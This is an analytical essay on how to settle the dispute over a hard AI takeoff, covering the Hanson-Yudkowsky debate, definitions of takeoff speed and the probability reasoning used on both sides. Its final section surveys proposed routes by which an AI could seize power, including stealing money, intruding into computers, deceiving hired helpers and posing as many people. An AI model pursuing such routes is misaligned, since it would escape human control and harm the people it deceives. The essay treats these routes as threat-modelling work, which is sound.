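# Methods for settling the dispute over a hard AI takeoff

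## What the dispute is about and the two ways proposed to settle it

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, together with the change in the world that follows. A hard takeoff, also called a "fast takeoff" or "foom", would last days to months, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond. A soft takeoff would take years or decades. The usual mechanism proposed for a hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in the 1960s. The dispute over takeoff speed took its present shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

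Yudkowsky illustrated the loop there with a deliberately unrealistic example. Chip engineers double the speed of computers with every eighteen months of work, and the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, the next take four and a half, and so on. The intervals add up to three years. In the continuous version, the engineers' experienced time y obeys dy/dt = e^y, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky said physical limits would stop the process before then, but the example shows how the feedback steepens a growth curve.

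The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, in general, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, that effort rises with the AI's own ability. Progress then speeds up only if the difficulty rises more slowly than the effort.

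### How fast is fast?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to an intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A hard takeoff, which takes days to months, therefore falls partly in his fast class and partly at the short end of his moderate one. Both the start and the end of a takeoff are hard to identify. AI Impacts, a research group, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and an AI that beats people at some tasks long before others has no obvious moment of reaching "human level".

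Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided such thresholds in 2018 by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast, unless output never doubles within a year, in which case there may be no takeoff. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

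So "slow" here is a relative term. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. Taking human output as a constant 1, the numbers run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
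| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output doesn't double within a single year until year 5. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, even though AI has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. Growth can be gradual and still be steep. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes this point about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

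The same future can be fast on one measure and slow on the other. Suppose a laboratory's system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, but building factories and getting regulatory approval take time, so world output doubles over the following four years before it ever doubles in one. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure but slow by Christiano's. The reverse can also happen. Suppose abilities climb steadily for twenty years while the law keeps the systems out of use. When the ban ends, output doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling before it.

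Christiano's test also mixes the speed of a takeoff with its timing. Early systems need years of wide use before they can double the economy. Someone who expects superintelligence very soon, and expects output to explode right after it, will therefore tend to predict a "fast" takeoff, even if they expect technical progress to be smooth.

### Capability and impact

The measures diverge because the word "takeoff" covers two questions. The capability question is how fast AI abilities would grow once AI does the research. The impact question is how fast those abilities would lead to power over the physical world and the economy, or to changes in them. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* combines the two by defining takeoff as an AI's progress from some threshold of capability to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization, as if superintelligence automatically brought that control.

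Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, draw nearly the same line. They treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a disputant's mind about the main issue. The historical record suggests that economic impact would be delayed. When American manufacturers electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI would face the same lag, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Electric motors could not do that, so the precedent is weaker than it looks, though it still has some force where the delay comes from construction or permits.

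People also disagree about how closely the two speeds are linked. Those who expect a gradual takeoff generally think each improvement will reach the market, and have visible effects, before the next big one. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think a laboratory could develop systems far more capable than anything it sells. Sarma and colleagues note that this second possibility worries some observers because outsiders would see little of the gain until the laboratory decided to deploy it.

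### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and both thought it would bring almost unprecedented risk. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

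As Hanson paraphrased him, Yudkowsky expected an AI to start improving itself slowly and out of sight, go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, and then be able to take over the world. Alexander remembers Yudkowsky's range as looser, from a few hours to a few years depending on the starting point. Hanson expected the first human-level AI to consist of emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He also expected fast growth. He counted four occasions on which a faster mode of growth had appeared (animal brains, humans, farming, industry), and the pattern suggested to him that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. But he rejected the idea that a single AI would outgrow everyone else. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that the issue is how fast one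 AI system grows relative to the entire rest of the world.

Hanson compared the lone winner to UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team set out to build software that would help it build better software. In 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the team failed because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

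Yudkowsky called the analogy "flabbergasting". He argued that Engelbart's inventions did little to speed up further invention, like bonds that pay too little interest to buy many more bonds. His objection to the four growth modes was that a trend results from some cause and gives no guidance once that cause changes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, came from engineers thinking at human speed, so no one can predict from the curve alone what happens when the engineers think a million times faster. He also thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category very nearly assumed the conclusion. He preferred to reason from causes, though he admitted that this yielded only loose, qualitative results such as "things should speed up here".

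Hanson answered that everybody reasons with abstractions and that the useful question is which ones have earned trust. Thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his concept of "optimization" himself and few others had applied it.

Both criticisms seem right to me, or at least neither man disposed of the other's.

Four events are a small sample, and Hanson himself gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky could not think of a past case in which causal reasoning had clashed with a trend across such a change, so his method had no track record on this kind of problem either. Later events did not match either man's starting picture. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, as Alexander points out, and it did so in public, with ChatGPT reaching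 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither development shows how fast progress would be once AI does the research.

Alexander uses an old name for this kind of argument, "reference class tennis". One side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other answers with the atomic bomb, and there are enough precedents to support any conclusion.

### Listing the mechanisms, or building one path

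Disputants who want something firmer than analogy have used two methods. The first, a strategy survey, lists the possible mechanisms of a fast takeoff, or the obstacles to one, and judges each. Hanson drew up an early example during the 2008 debate, listing factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead of the rest. For instance, the gap is wider when a design depends on a few crucial choices and narrower when information leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and proposed more, among them the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson was not sure he understood that factor, but he worked many of the other proposals into the list, which has fifteen factors in its published form. The list did not weight the factors, so the two could agree on most of it and still disagree about how likely a hard takeoff was. Two days later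 Hanson was still describing a gap of more than ten to one between their probabilities.

A constructed route is one concrete sequence of steps from a starting point to a fast takeoff, offered as plausible. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a well-known recent example. Sarma and colleagues describe it as tracing a specific trajectory from existing systems through rapid capability gains to automated AI research. A critic can check each step of such a story and identify which one fails, which is hard to do with a general appeal to feedback loops. But the whole story depends on every step being right.

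Writers have applied both methods to both questions. A survey may cover ways for an AI to improve its own software, which bears on capability, or ways for it to acquire money, computers and factories, which bears on impact. Similarly, a route may cover only events inside a laboratory or continue into the physical world. Answering one question does not answer the other, since a convincing route to superintelligent software does not show how long the AI would take to acquire factories.

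### Possible, likely, inevitable

It also matters whether a list or a story is supposed to show that a hard takeoff is possible, likely or inevitable. A hard takeoff is possible if some course of events leads to one and nothing known rules it out. Showing that it is likely requires weighing that course against all the others, and showing that it is inevitable requires ruling the others out. Few of the main disputants deny that a hard takeoff is possible. Hanson put the probability below 1% but above zero, and Christiano, the leading gradualist of recent years, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three when Alexander wrote.

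Phil Goetz, a programmer who had designed AI software for DARPA, the American military's research agency, complained in 2008 that the debate kept shifting from one claim to another. He was commenting on a post in which Yudkowsky offered several arguments for a hard takeoff, each of which Yudkowsky thought might be enough on its own. Goetz wrote that critics kept saying other outcomes were possible, and Yudkowsky kept replying that foom was possible, while implying that his arguments "prove 'FOOM is inevitable'". Goetz noticed a similar shift over timing. Critics said that the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace, and Yudkowsky answered that the process must eventually become much faster, but these statements can both be true.

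The complaint fits Yudkowsky's rhetoric but is a little unfair to his position. He held that most self-improving systems would stall, perhaps for a billion years. He thought the middle case, growth at a pace people could follow, was improbable because the returns to each improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. Goetz replied that negative feedback somewhere in the process could produce the middle case. He added that someone who declines to predict the trajectory in numbers has no basis for calling one range of trajectories improbable. The second reply is stronger, because the width of the middle range depends on quantities that Yudkowsky said he could not supply. Goetz did not object to calling foom probable, but he wanted equations with specific numbers to support calling it "almost inevitable".

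He had a practical reason for insisting. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 90% probability, and some safety strategy has a 1% chance of making it survivable but would be deadly in the other 10% of cases, which people would otherwise have survived. Anyone who treats the 90% as certainty will adopt the strategy, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and takes away 10.

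## What a list of strategies or a single route can prove in principle

One sound route to a hard takeoff is enough to refute the claim that a hard takeoff is impossible. But finding a fatal flaw in every strategy on a list doesn't prove the claim, because a strategy missing from the list may still work.

A route is sound, though, only if every step is possible in the real world, and a coherent story can fail that test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), a blog post that argues from possibilities, asked how anyone can assert that a thing is possible without having already designed it. Requiring a design is too strict as a general rule, since birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anybody could design an aeroplane. But human brains show only that human-level intelligence is possible, and nothing in nature has gone from there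 to far beyond it in a week. So most constructed routes show only that critics have not yet found a step that fails, which is weaker than showing that a hard takeoff is possible.

Likelihood is harder to establish, and a route becomes less likely with each uncertain step it adds. If a route has seven steps, and each has a 90% chance of working given that the earlier ones worked, the whole route has a 48% chance of working (0.9^7). At 70% a step, the chance is 8%. A seemingly mild disagreement of 20 percentage points on each step therefore changes the estimate for the whole route by a factor of about six.

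Either figure is only a lower bound on the probability of a hard takeoff, because a takeoff could also happen in some other way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI catastrophes. The total probability of an outcome is its probability through the specified route plus its probability through all other routes, and dropping the second term requires explicitly assuming that it is zero.

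### Adding up strategies

A survey of strategies looks stronger because only one item on it has to work. Such an argument is disjunctive, meaning that its conclusion holds if any one of several claims is true. A route is conjunctive, since it needs all its claims. How much a disjunctive argument gains from its length depends on how its items are related. Take five strategies, each with a 10% chance of producing a hard takeoff:

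| How the five strategies are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| No two can both work | 50% |
| Independent of one another | 41% |
| All need one premise with a 30% chance, and each then works one time in three | 26% |
| They stand or fall together | 10% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.9^5, and the third is 0.3 × (1 − (2/3)^5). With ten strategies instead of five, the independent case rises to 65%, but the shared-premise case rises only to 29%. Adding more or better strategies can never raise the shared-premise case above 30%.

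*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula for the probability of disaster. Transformative AI arrives with probability p1 and, if it arrives, takes over with probability p2. Disaster then follows if the AI is misaligned (p3), or if it is aligned but people cannot correct it (p4). The total is p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4, where the factor (1 − p3) prevents counting misaligned cases twice. If p1 and p2 are both one half, the total cannot exceed 25%, however many further paths from takeover to disaster are added.

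Strategies for a fast takeoff also share premises. Most ways for an AI to improve its own software work only if large improvements remain to be found, and most require computing power to test those improvements. Assessing each strategy separately can obscure these shared premises, because they aren't listed as strategies.

### Searching and finding nothing

Surveys are also useful to sceptics, because if people have looked hard for a fast route and every candidate fails, that is some evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a fast route exists, and a 60% chance that a search would find it if it does. Before the search, there is a 20% chance that a route exists and the search will miss it, and a 50% chance that no route exists. If the search finds nothing, the estimated chance that a fast route exists falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%.

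That drop is real, but it is too small to support the sceptic's "very unlikely". To bring the estimate from 50% down to 5%, the search would need about a 95% chance of finding a route if one exists. If the chance were 10%, the estimate would fall only to 47%. The 10% figure deserves some weight, because the searchers are people trying to anticipate what something cleverer than people could do.

The calculation also assumes that a search never turns up a false route, but plausible routes are easier to write than sound ones. If the search would produce a convincing but unworkable route 30% of the time when no real one exists, finding a route raises the estimate from 50% to only 67%, and finding nothing lowers it to 36%.

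In *The No Alternatives Argument*, the philosophers of science Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study a closely related inference. They conclude that scientists' failure to find a rival to a theory can confirm the theory, but that the failure alone doesn't determine how much. The effect may be negligible, and it may differ between string theory, palaeontology and a detective story. For takeoff, the missing quantity is the 60%, and no one has a track record from which to estimate it.

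A survey can therefore support "unlikely" only if it is nearly complete. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne faced this problem on a related question, the chance of an AI catastrophe. They listed four ways for humanity to survive: science stalls, governments ban the research, AI turns out to have compatible goals, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. They then multiplied the chances that each one fails, given that those before it failed, to get the chance of catastrophe. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objected that any overlooked way of surviving makes the result too high. His example was a world of many powerful AIs, none aligned with people, that hold one another in check. Adding a fifth item, "anything else", formally completes the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios nobody has thought of.

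Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their figure is an upper bound but argued that it is close to the true value. They compared their method to listing the reasons a friend might not come to a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Other reasons exist, but it would be strange if one of them turned out to be the cause. This analogy makes the method look more reliable than it is. People have skipped many parties, so the usual reasons are well known, but nobody has watched a takeoff succeed or fail.

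Dung proposed estimating an outcome's probability from two lists, one of ways to reach it and one of ways to avoid it. If the lists are incomplete, the first understates the probability and the second overstates it, so together they give a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate is wrong. A list of takeoff mechanisms and a list of obstacles would bound the probability of a hard takeoff in the same way if the individual estimates were right, but overestimating even one mechanism could make the lower bound too high.

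### Yudkowsky's antipredictions

*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* explains how Yudkowsky reached conclusions about the future without the well-tested abstractions that Hanson wanted. He tried to ask whether anything prohibited each possibility, rather than what would happen, and he pictured several permitted possibilities instead of relying on one. He granted that specific pictures can bias the person who imagines them, an effect psychologists have measured in the laboratory. He also noticed that a list of alternatives can sound less persuasive than a single claim. Trial lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money or for love or for revenge because it sounds weak, although it is more probable than any one of those motives alone.

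Yudkowsky next worked out arguments in detail and then compressed them until they would fit on a T-shirt. In one slogan, he asked what happens to the doubling of computing power once computers do the research. In another, he argued that humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains but very different powers, so ability must rise steeply with small changes to the brain. In a third, he pointed out that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware. He said he wouldn't find a slogan compelling by itself. But a detailed argument that still makes sense when compressed does not depend on every detail being true.

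This is a fair but limited answer to the problem with seven-step routes. The compression leaves a premise that many detailed stories share, but the test doesn't establish how probable that premise is. Yudkowsky called the three slogans "to some extent disjunctive", yet the two about chimpanzees depend on much the same idea, that power rises steeply with modest changes to a brain. A commenter attacked this idea directly, writing that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of other dolphins, comparable to the human figure, without being massively more powerful. If that objection works, it weakens both slogans, so each adds less support to the other than an independent argument would.

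The post's most ambitious idea is the antiprediction, a forecast that sounds bold but only denies something narrow. Yudkowsky's example is a man who told a reporter that his odds in a new lottery were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man had divided his belief evenly between two outcomes when he should have spread it over millions of number combinations. Predicting that he won't win seems to require special knowledge but requires almost none. Likewise, "aliens won't look like us" may sound like a daring prediction to anyone who grew up watching television aliens with two arms and five fingers.

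Yudkowsky then applied this to takeoff speed. The Planck time is a tiny natural unit of duration in physics, and a week contains about 10^49 of them. He saw nothing special about the durations that matter to humans on a scale running from the Planck time to the age of the universe. He therefore concluded that an AI running on 2 GHz processors, if it takes off at all, will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between them is narrow on that scale. At two billion operations a second, 10^15 operations take just under six days and 10^19 take about 158 years, which gives the estimate of "less than a week or more than a century".

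The trouble is that the answer depends on what one is indifferent about. The table spreads belief evenly in four ways:

| Belief spread evenly over | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude of duration, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Orders of magnitude of duration, from an hour to 10,000 years | 27% | 50% | 23% |
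| Duration itself, from an hour to 10,000 years | almost 0 | 2% | 98% |
| Speed (one divided by duration), over the same range | 99% | 1% | almost 0 |

Yudkowsky's scale has the advantage that counting in orders of magnitude gives the same answer for duration as for speed, while the last two rows of the table contradict each other. That answers half of the objection, but the other half, about the endpoints, is more damaging. Most of the range in the first row consists of durations shorter than a single processor cycle, which no takeoff could have. With more sensible limits, the supposedly narrow target in the middle becomes the most likely outcome.

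Indifference is also the wrong starting point for someone with relevant knowledge. Goetz pointed out that humans would do all the early work of improving an AI, possibly for many years, and that it would still rely on the human economy to build its parts afterwards. Human timescales are therefore relevant to how long the process takes, rather than an arbitrary part of the range of possible durations. His point matters more for the impact question, where factories matter, than for the capability question, which measures time only from when AI does the research.

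Even if its premises are granted, the argument supports only "under a week or over a century", and concluding "under a week" requires another step. Yudkowsky added that a slow AI would lose out to a faster one. This is a better argument than the appeal to indifference, because when many projects are under way, the fastest determines the timescale. But it assumes that a fast one is feasible, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky called the whole argument "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it to show how a near-empty prediction can sound astonishing.

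He also judged the strength of his predictions by how indignant he would feel if they failed. His benchmark was the shock of finding banks charging negative interest on loans. A commenter replied that this had already happened briefly and linked to a New York Times markets report from the same week.

### Kruel's supermarket

By 2011 people around the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, regularly described their case as disjunctive. In a draft, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can happen along many paths, and warned that people underestimate how likely such events are. Alexander Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, answered that calling the case disjunctive does not by itself support it.

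Kruel's example is the prediction that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. It seems easy to satisfy when described by the reasons she might go, such as being hungry, being thirsty or needing a coffee machine, but she must also have money and some need, and the shop must be open. The prediction is the same under either description, and it is never more probable than its requirements. Kruel added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog. He thought the case for AI risk had requirements hidden in the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement", and that defining those terms properly would reveal a long list of claims that must all be true, which would lower the probability.

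The first half of this is right and restates the 26% case in words. The second half goes too far, because spelling out a concept lowers its probability only where the details could fail separately. "The supermarket is open" is a real condition, but adding "the supermarket has a door" doesn't lower the probability further, because open supermarkets have doors. Kruel quotes the relevant rule elsewhere in the post, that when X makes Y nearly certain, the probability of both is nearly that of X alone.

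Commenters called the choice in Kruel's title a false dichotomy, because anyone can rewrite any such claim as an "or" of "ands" or as an "and" of "ors". One complained that Kruel had shown only that the scenario could be conjunctive, without naming the claims that would all have to be true. That complaint seems to defeat the post as an argument for a low probability, but the post still stands as a demand that the other side state its shared premises and put numbers on them.

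### The multiple stage fallacy

Listing the stages an outcome must pass through can also mislead. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Trump then won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.

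The chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that this rule does not assume that the events are independent. The multiplication is valid, and the mistakes come from the probabilities people put into it.

Suppose the 70% chance for each step of the seven-step route is an average over two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI progress is easy and every step works 95% of the time. In the other, it is hard and every step works 45% of the time. The whole route then has a 35% chance, instead of the 8% it would have if the steps were independent, because success at one step is evidence of living in the easy world. Someone who had seen the first four steps succeed should be 93% confident that the fifth will too. Arbital suggests that people who only imagine the early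 successes don't raise their confidence that far, even when they know the rule.

Backups also raise a route's chance of success. If each of seven steps has a 70% chance of working, giving every step an independent and equally good backup raises that to 91%, and the whole route then has a 52% chance. Since people tend to give middling probabilities when asked, a sceptic can make the overall probability as low as they like by dividing the route into more steps.

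It is less clear how much the Trump forecast proves. Arbital says that a low advance estimate may have been reasonable and that the error was probably in the later stages. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, from a rival forecasting site, agrees that the six stages misled Silver's team but blames bias in the analysis. One miss cannot show that the method usually gives estimates that are too low. Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded that nobody should use it, calling it "a doomed methodology". That goes too far, because a constructed route is much harder to check without some estimate for each step, and ease of checking was its main advantage.

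The opposite error gets less attention. In the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a writer using the name TFD observes that slightly overestimating each of many alternatives can make almost anything look likely. If ten independent strategies each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%. Someone who estimates each at 8%, which still sounds low, gets 57%. TFD adds that people seldom show this calculation and instead say that the case is disjunctive, leaving the listener to judge the total by intuition.

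### Who has to prove what

If routes and lists leave the probability of a hard takeoff so uncertain, the starting probability matters a good deal. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have to overcome a strong presumption against it. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, and says it therefore needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, would not be enough. Thorstad never says the explosion is physically impossible, so even a perfectly sound route to one would not refute his position.

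How strong the evidence must be depends on how probable someone thought an intelligence explosion was to begin with. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, just to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20% needs evidence only four times as likely.

Thorstad starts with low confidence in the claim because fast growth usually stops. In 1960 a well-known model projected that world population, then growing faster than exponentially, would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. He gives four more grounds for doubt: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical resources run short, and large gains in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. His case depends mostly on these four grounds. There is some risk of counting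 them twice, once as the reason the claim is extraordinary and again as evidence against it.

Thorstad applies the standard to Bostrom's list of reasons why AI might stay easy to improve. He finds three of them plausible but over-interpreted. An AI might improve by refining a brain emulation, training on more data or running on better hardware, but the improvements need not be large or sustained enough for an explosion. The other two reasons are that one clever software insight might suffice, and that an AI might turn its general reasoning on itself. Thorstad says these only restate the hope, and that they need evidence to move from "bare possibility to scientific plausibility". He makes a similar complaint about David Chalmers, who argued from the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. That difference shows, at most, steep returns at one early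 point on the curve.

Thorstad thus treats sustained explosive growth as the strange outcome, judged against the history of growth, while Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if a takeoff happened to run at human speed, given all the possible speeds. Thorstad's comparison class at least consists of things that have happened, though it contains no case in which the product of the research did the research. Dung, writing about AI catastrophe, holds that neither side may assume its own view is true until someone refutes it, and that each should be confident only after giving strong arguments. That seems the better rule for takeoff as well, although everyone still needs a prior.

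Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have answered Thorstad partly by claiming less. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and that the objections to it have much less force. They also defend strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a model of their own. Into AI Safety's podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* discusses the habit of "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". Defending a weaker claim is legitimate as long as its defenders do not still draw the conclusions of the stronger one.

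Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a process in which each improvement takes more research than the last. An explosion still occurs if r*, a measure of the overall returns, is above 1. Each additional 1% of cumulative research changes the growth rate by r* − 1 percent, so the growth rate rises by 0.2% if r* is 1.2 and falls by 0.2% if it is 0.8. Ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad observes, lowers r*, but only measurement can show whether r* is above or below 1.

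A hard takeoff also doesn't need the most extreme kind of growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth to infinity by a finite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, which supports Thorstad's argument. It also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. Thorstad calculates that an intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. If each doubling took five weeks, the same growth would take less than a year.

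## Lists of ways an AI could gain power quickly

However able an AI is, it starts out as software on somebody's computers, and to change the world it needs a way to get money, factories and people willing to act for it. In 2014 Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), asked the readers of LessWrong to suggest ways. In her post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, she quoted a story by Yudkowsky in which an AI reaches nanotechnology by designing proteins, and asked what else an AI might do if that failed. She wanted mechanisms that lead from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, using technology that ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years.

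In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser explained how a researcher could turn the answers into a survey. The researcher would collect ideas from the post, experts and fiction, then check how plausible each one is and work out some details. They would next remove anything destructive and non-obvious that people could do without a superintelligence. Finally, they would organise the remaining mechanisms, summarise each in an academic style and discuss any general lessons.

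They gave two reasons for doing this. Knowing the routes would help people guard them or show that guarding them isn't feasible. People would also take AI risk more seriously if they could read conceivable scenarios instead of abstract models. One reader of Grace's post called the second aim a "Dark Arts exercise". That is harsh, since the guide states this aim openly, but the two aims do call for different lists, because a vivid mechanism persuades people even if it is unlikely, while a defender needs the likely mechanisms, however dull.

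Grace and Muehlhauser assumed an AI that already outperforms humans in every mental job, so their survey covers only impact, not capability. Their method doesn't include estimating how long any route to power would take. That makes sense for people who want to block the routes, but it limits how much the finished list could help settle the dispute over speed.

### What readers proposed

The replies fall into five kinds. The last column gives the most obvious limit on the pace of each.

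| Kind | Typical proposals | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Freelance work online, trading, running a very successful company | Customers, competitors and the size of markets |
| Computer intrusion | Taking over badly secured machines and using them to reach others | Detection, and how much those machines control |
| Persuasion | Recruiting helpers, posing as many different people, leading a movement | How soon people come to trust and obey |
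| New technology | Robots, factories that copy themselves, biotechnology | Experiments and construction |
| Legitimate authority | Advice so good that everyone follows it, or control that firms hand over to keep up with rivals | Adoption and law |

Most proposals combined several ways of gaining power. Typically the AI earns or steals money, uses it to rent computers, and pays people who don't know who they are working for.

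One reader proposed a rule to exclude magic. The AI may have any skill that some human has had, use it without mistakes or fatigue, and do a great many things at once, but it may not discover new physics. Under this rule, earning money online, moving it and renting computing power all looked feasible with the services available in 2014. Controlling physical things looked harder, because the reader doubted that the robots of the time could do the shopping. The rule also allowed a plan to recruit a secret society of devoted helpers, since people have carried out each of its steps before. Yet the reader admitted that the whole plan still sounded like nanotechnology under another name, which suggests that limiting each step does little to limit what a long chain of steps can achieve.

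### Which technology, and how much time?

Several readers objected that Grace had not specified a level of technology, apart from the fifteen-year guideline. One said that serious analysis would need at least a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's hardware and energy needs, and its motives, and that without them she was asking for scary stories. Another offered a story set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, and soon the AI does the calculations for every big company and takes over the world.

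The serious argument in the parody is that by the time people can build an AI that does some impressive thing, the underlying technology may let ordinary tools do it too. The 1920 AI gains power by doing what spreadsheets did later, but spreadsheets arrived without AI and didn't let anyone take over the world. This argument works well against stories in which an AI has the products of 2050 and everyone else has those of 2014. It works less well against stories in which an AI invents such a product first and uses it before anyone catches up. Whether an AI could get that far ahead is the question about capability that the list had set aside.

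Another reader objected to the sums of money. By this reader's estimate, an AI that captured all high-frequency trading would earn one or two billion dollars a year, against a world output of $85 trillion. The reader proposed defining a takeover as control of a quarter of that output. Reaching that level from $2 billion takes a little over thirteen doublings, which would take about thirteen years if the AI's income doubled every year, or about six months if it doubled every two weeks. The commercial mechanisms therefore look slow unless something speeds them up.

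A quarter of world output is only one possible threshold for a takeover. Another reader said an AI has taken over when it could turn all the world's production to making paperclips, and a third wondered whether an unseen AI that always gets its way over public spending would count. People who agree entirely about a mechanism can still disagree about how long it takes, because they are measuring to different endpoints.

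The growth of the most successful companies gives some idea of how quickly an AI could gain power. One reader imagined that Google's founders had stumbled on an AI that invented their search engine, and wrote that Google now controlled a very large share of the world's computing. A second reader checked and estimated that Google had 2–3% of the world's servers, perhaps 4%, after about sixteen years of extraordinary growth.

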